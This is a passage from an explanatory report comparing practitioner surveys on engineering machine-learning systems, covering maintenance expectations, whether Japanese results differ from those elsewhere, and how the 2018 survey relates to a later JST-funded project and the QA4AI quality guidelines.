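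In 2018 many more respondents named long-term maintenance as important for future projects than for past ones. The later figures show that practice elsewhere often did not yet reflect that concern, though they cannot show whether the respondents were right about their own projects. The synthesis also suggests this gap, with 15 papers reporting that teams think about monitoring and future changes mostly after launch.

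Whether ML systems need more maintenance than other software is less clear. Some of Wan and colleagues' interviewees expected them to need less, because a system can detect its own decline and retrain on new data. In the survey, ML practitioners reported putting slightly less effort into maintenance than other practitioners, but the difference was not significant (−0.15). They agreed more strongly that requirements should allow for performance getting worse over time (0.29). These views are compatible, since a team can expect a model to decline and also expect retraining to be routine. The second expectation may be optimistic, because few organisations in the 2022 survey had automated retraining.

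### Is any of the difference Japanese?

None of these studies can isolate the effect of the country where respondents work. Only five of the 342 respondents to Wan and colleagues lived in Japan, while 74% lived in China. Most responses to Kalinowski and colleagues came from Europe and South America, chiefly from the researchers' own countries. Both surveys also differ from the Japanese one in their questions and in their respondents' jobs. A third of the Japanese respondents worked in research and development and almost a third in manufacturing, whereas data scientists were the largest group in the 2022 survey. Isolating the effect of the country would require giving the same questionnaire to people in similar jobs in Japan and elsewhere at about the same time.

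Practitioners in many countries report unrealistic expectations, including from managers in their own companies, so Japanese firms' reliance on outside suppliers can't be the main cause of the trouble with customers. That reliance may have made the problem worse.

The newest practitioner answers in this comparison date from April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and don't cover systems built on large language models. In *State-of-the-Art and Challenges of Engineering ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Assres, Bhandari and colleagues bring the list of challenges up to 2025. They name data quality, explainability, continuous monitoring and security, among others, and call for specialised testing. Their list overlaps considerably with the 2018 answers, but they reviewed published research, where a difficulty may keep appearing for years after practitioners have learnt to handle it.

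### What followed in Japan

Yoshioka's JST-funded project began on 15 November 2018, about four months after the questionnaire closed. Yoshioka's first annual report to JST describes how the project chose its topics. A group at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, under Naoshi Uchihira, analysed questionnaires that various organisations had already run and held a workshop to sort out the problems and needs. It then picked four companies for the February 2019 interviews and mapped issues and needs from what they said.

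The annual report doesn't name the questionnaires, but the MLSE survey was very probably one of them, because Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues print its results next to the interviews on their poster about the project. If so, the survey had a modest, practical influence on what the project asked companies about, and the interviews partly supplied the closer questioning that the survey form had left out. The poster lists 18 project members from industry and 16 from universities and research institutes, so some of the people discussing these needs built such systems for a living.

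There is much less evidence that the survey influenced Japan's quality guidelines. QA4AI, a consortium on quality assurance for AI products, already existed when the questionnaire went out, and it published its guidelines in May 2019, the same month Ishikawa and Yoshioka presented their paper. Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues list the consortium among their community activities, which suggests that the two groups were in contact. Giray mentions the guidelines as a response to the need for new quality standards but does not connect them with the survey. Existing concern about the quality of ML systems could have led to both the guidelines and the survey without either influencing the other.
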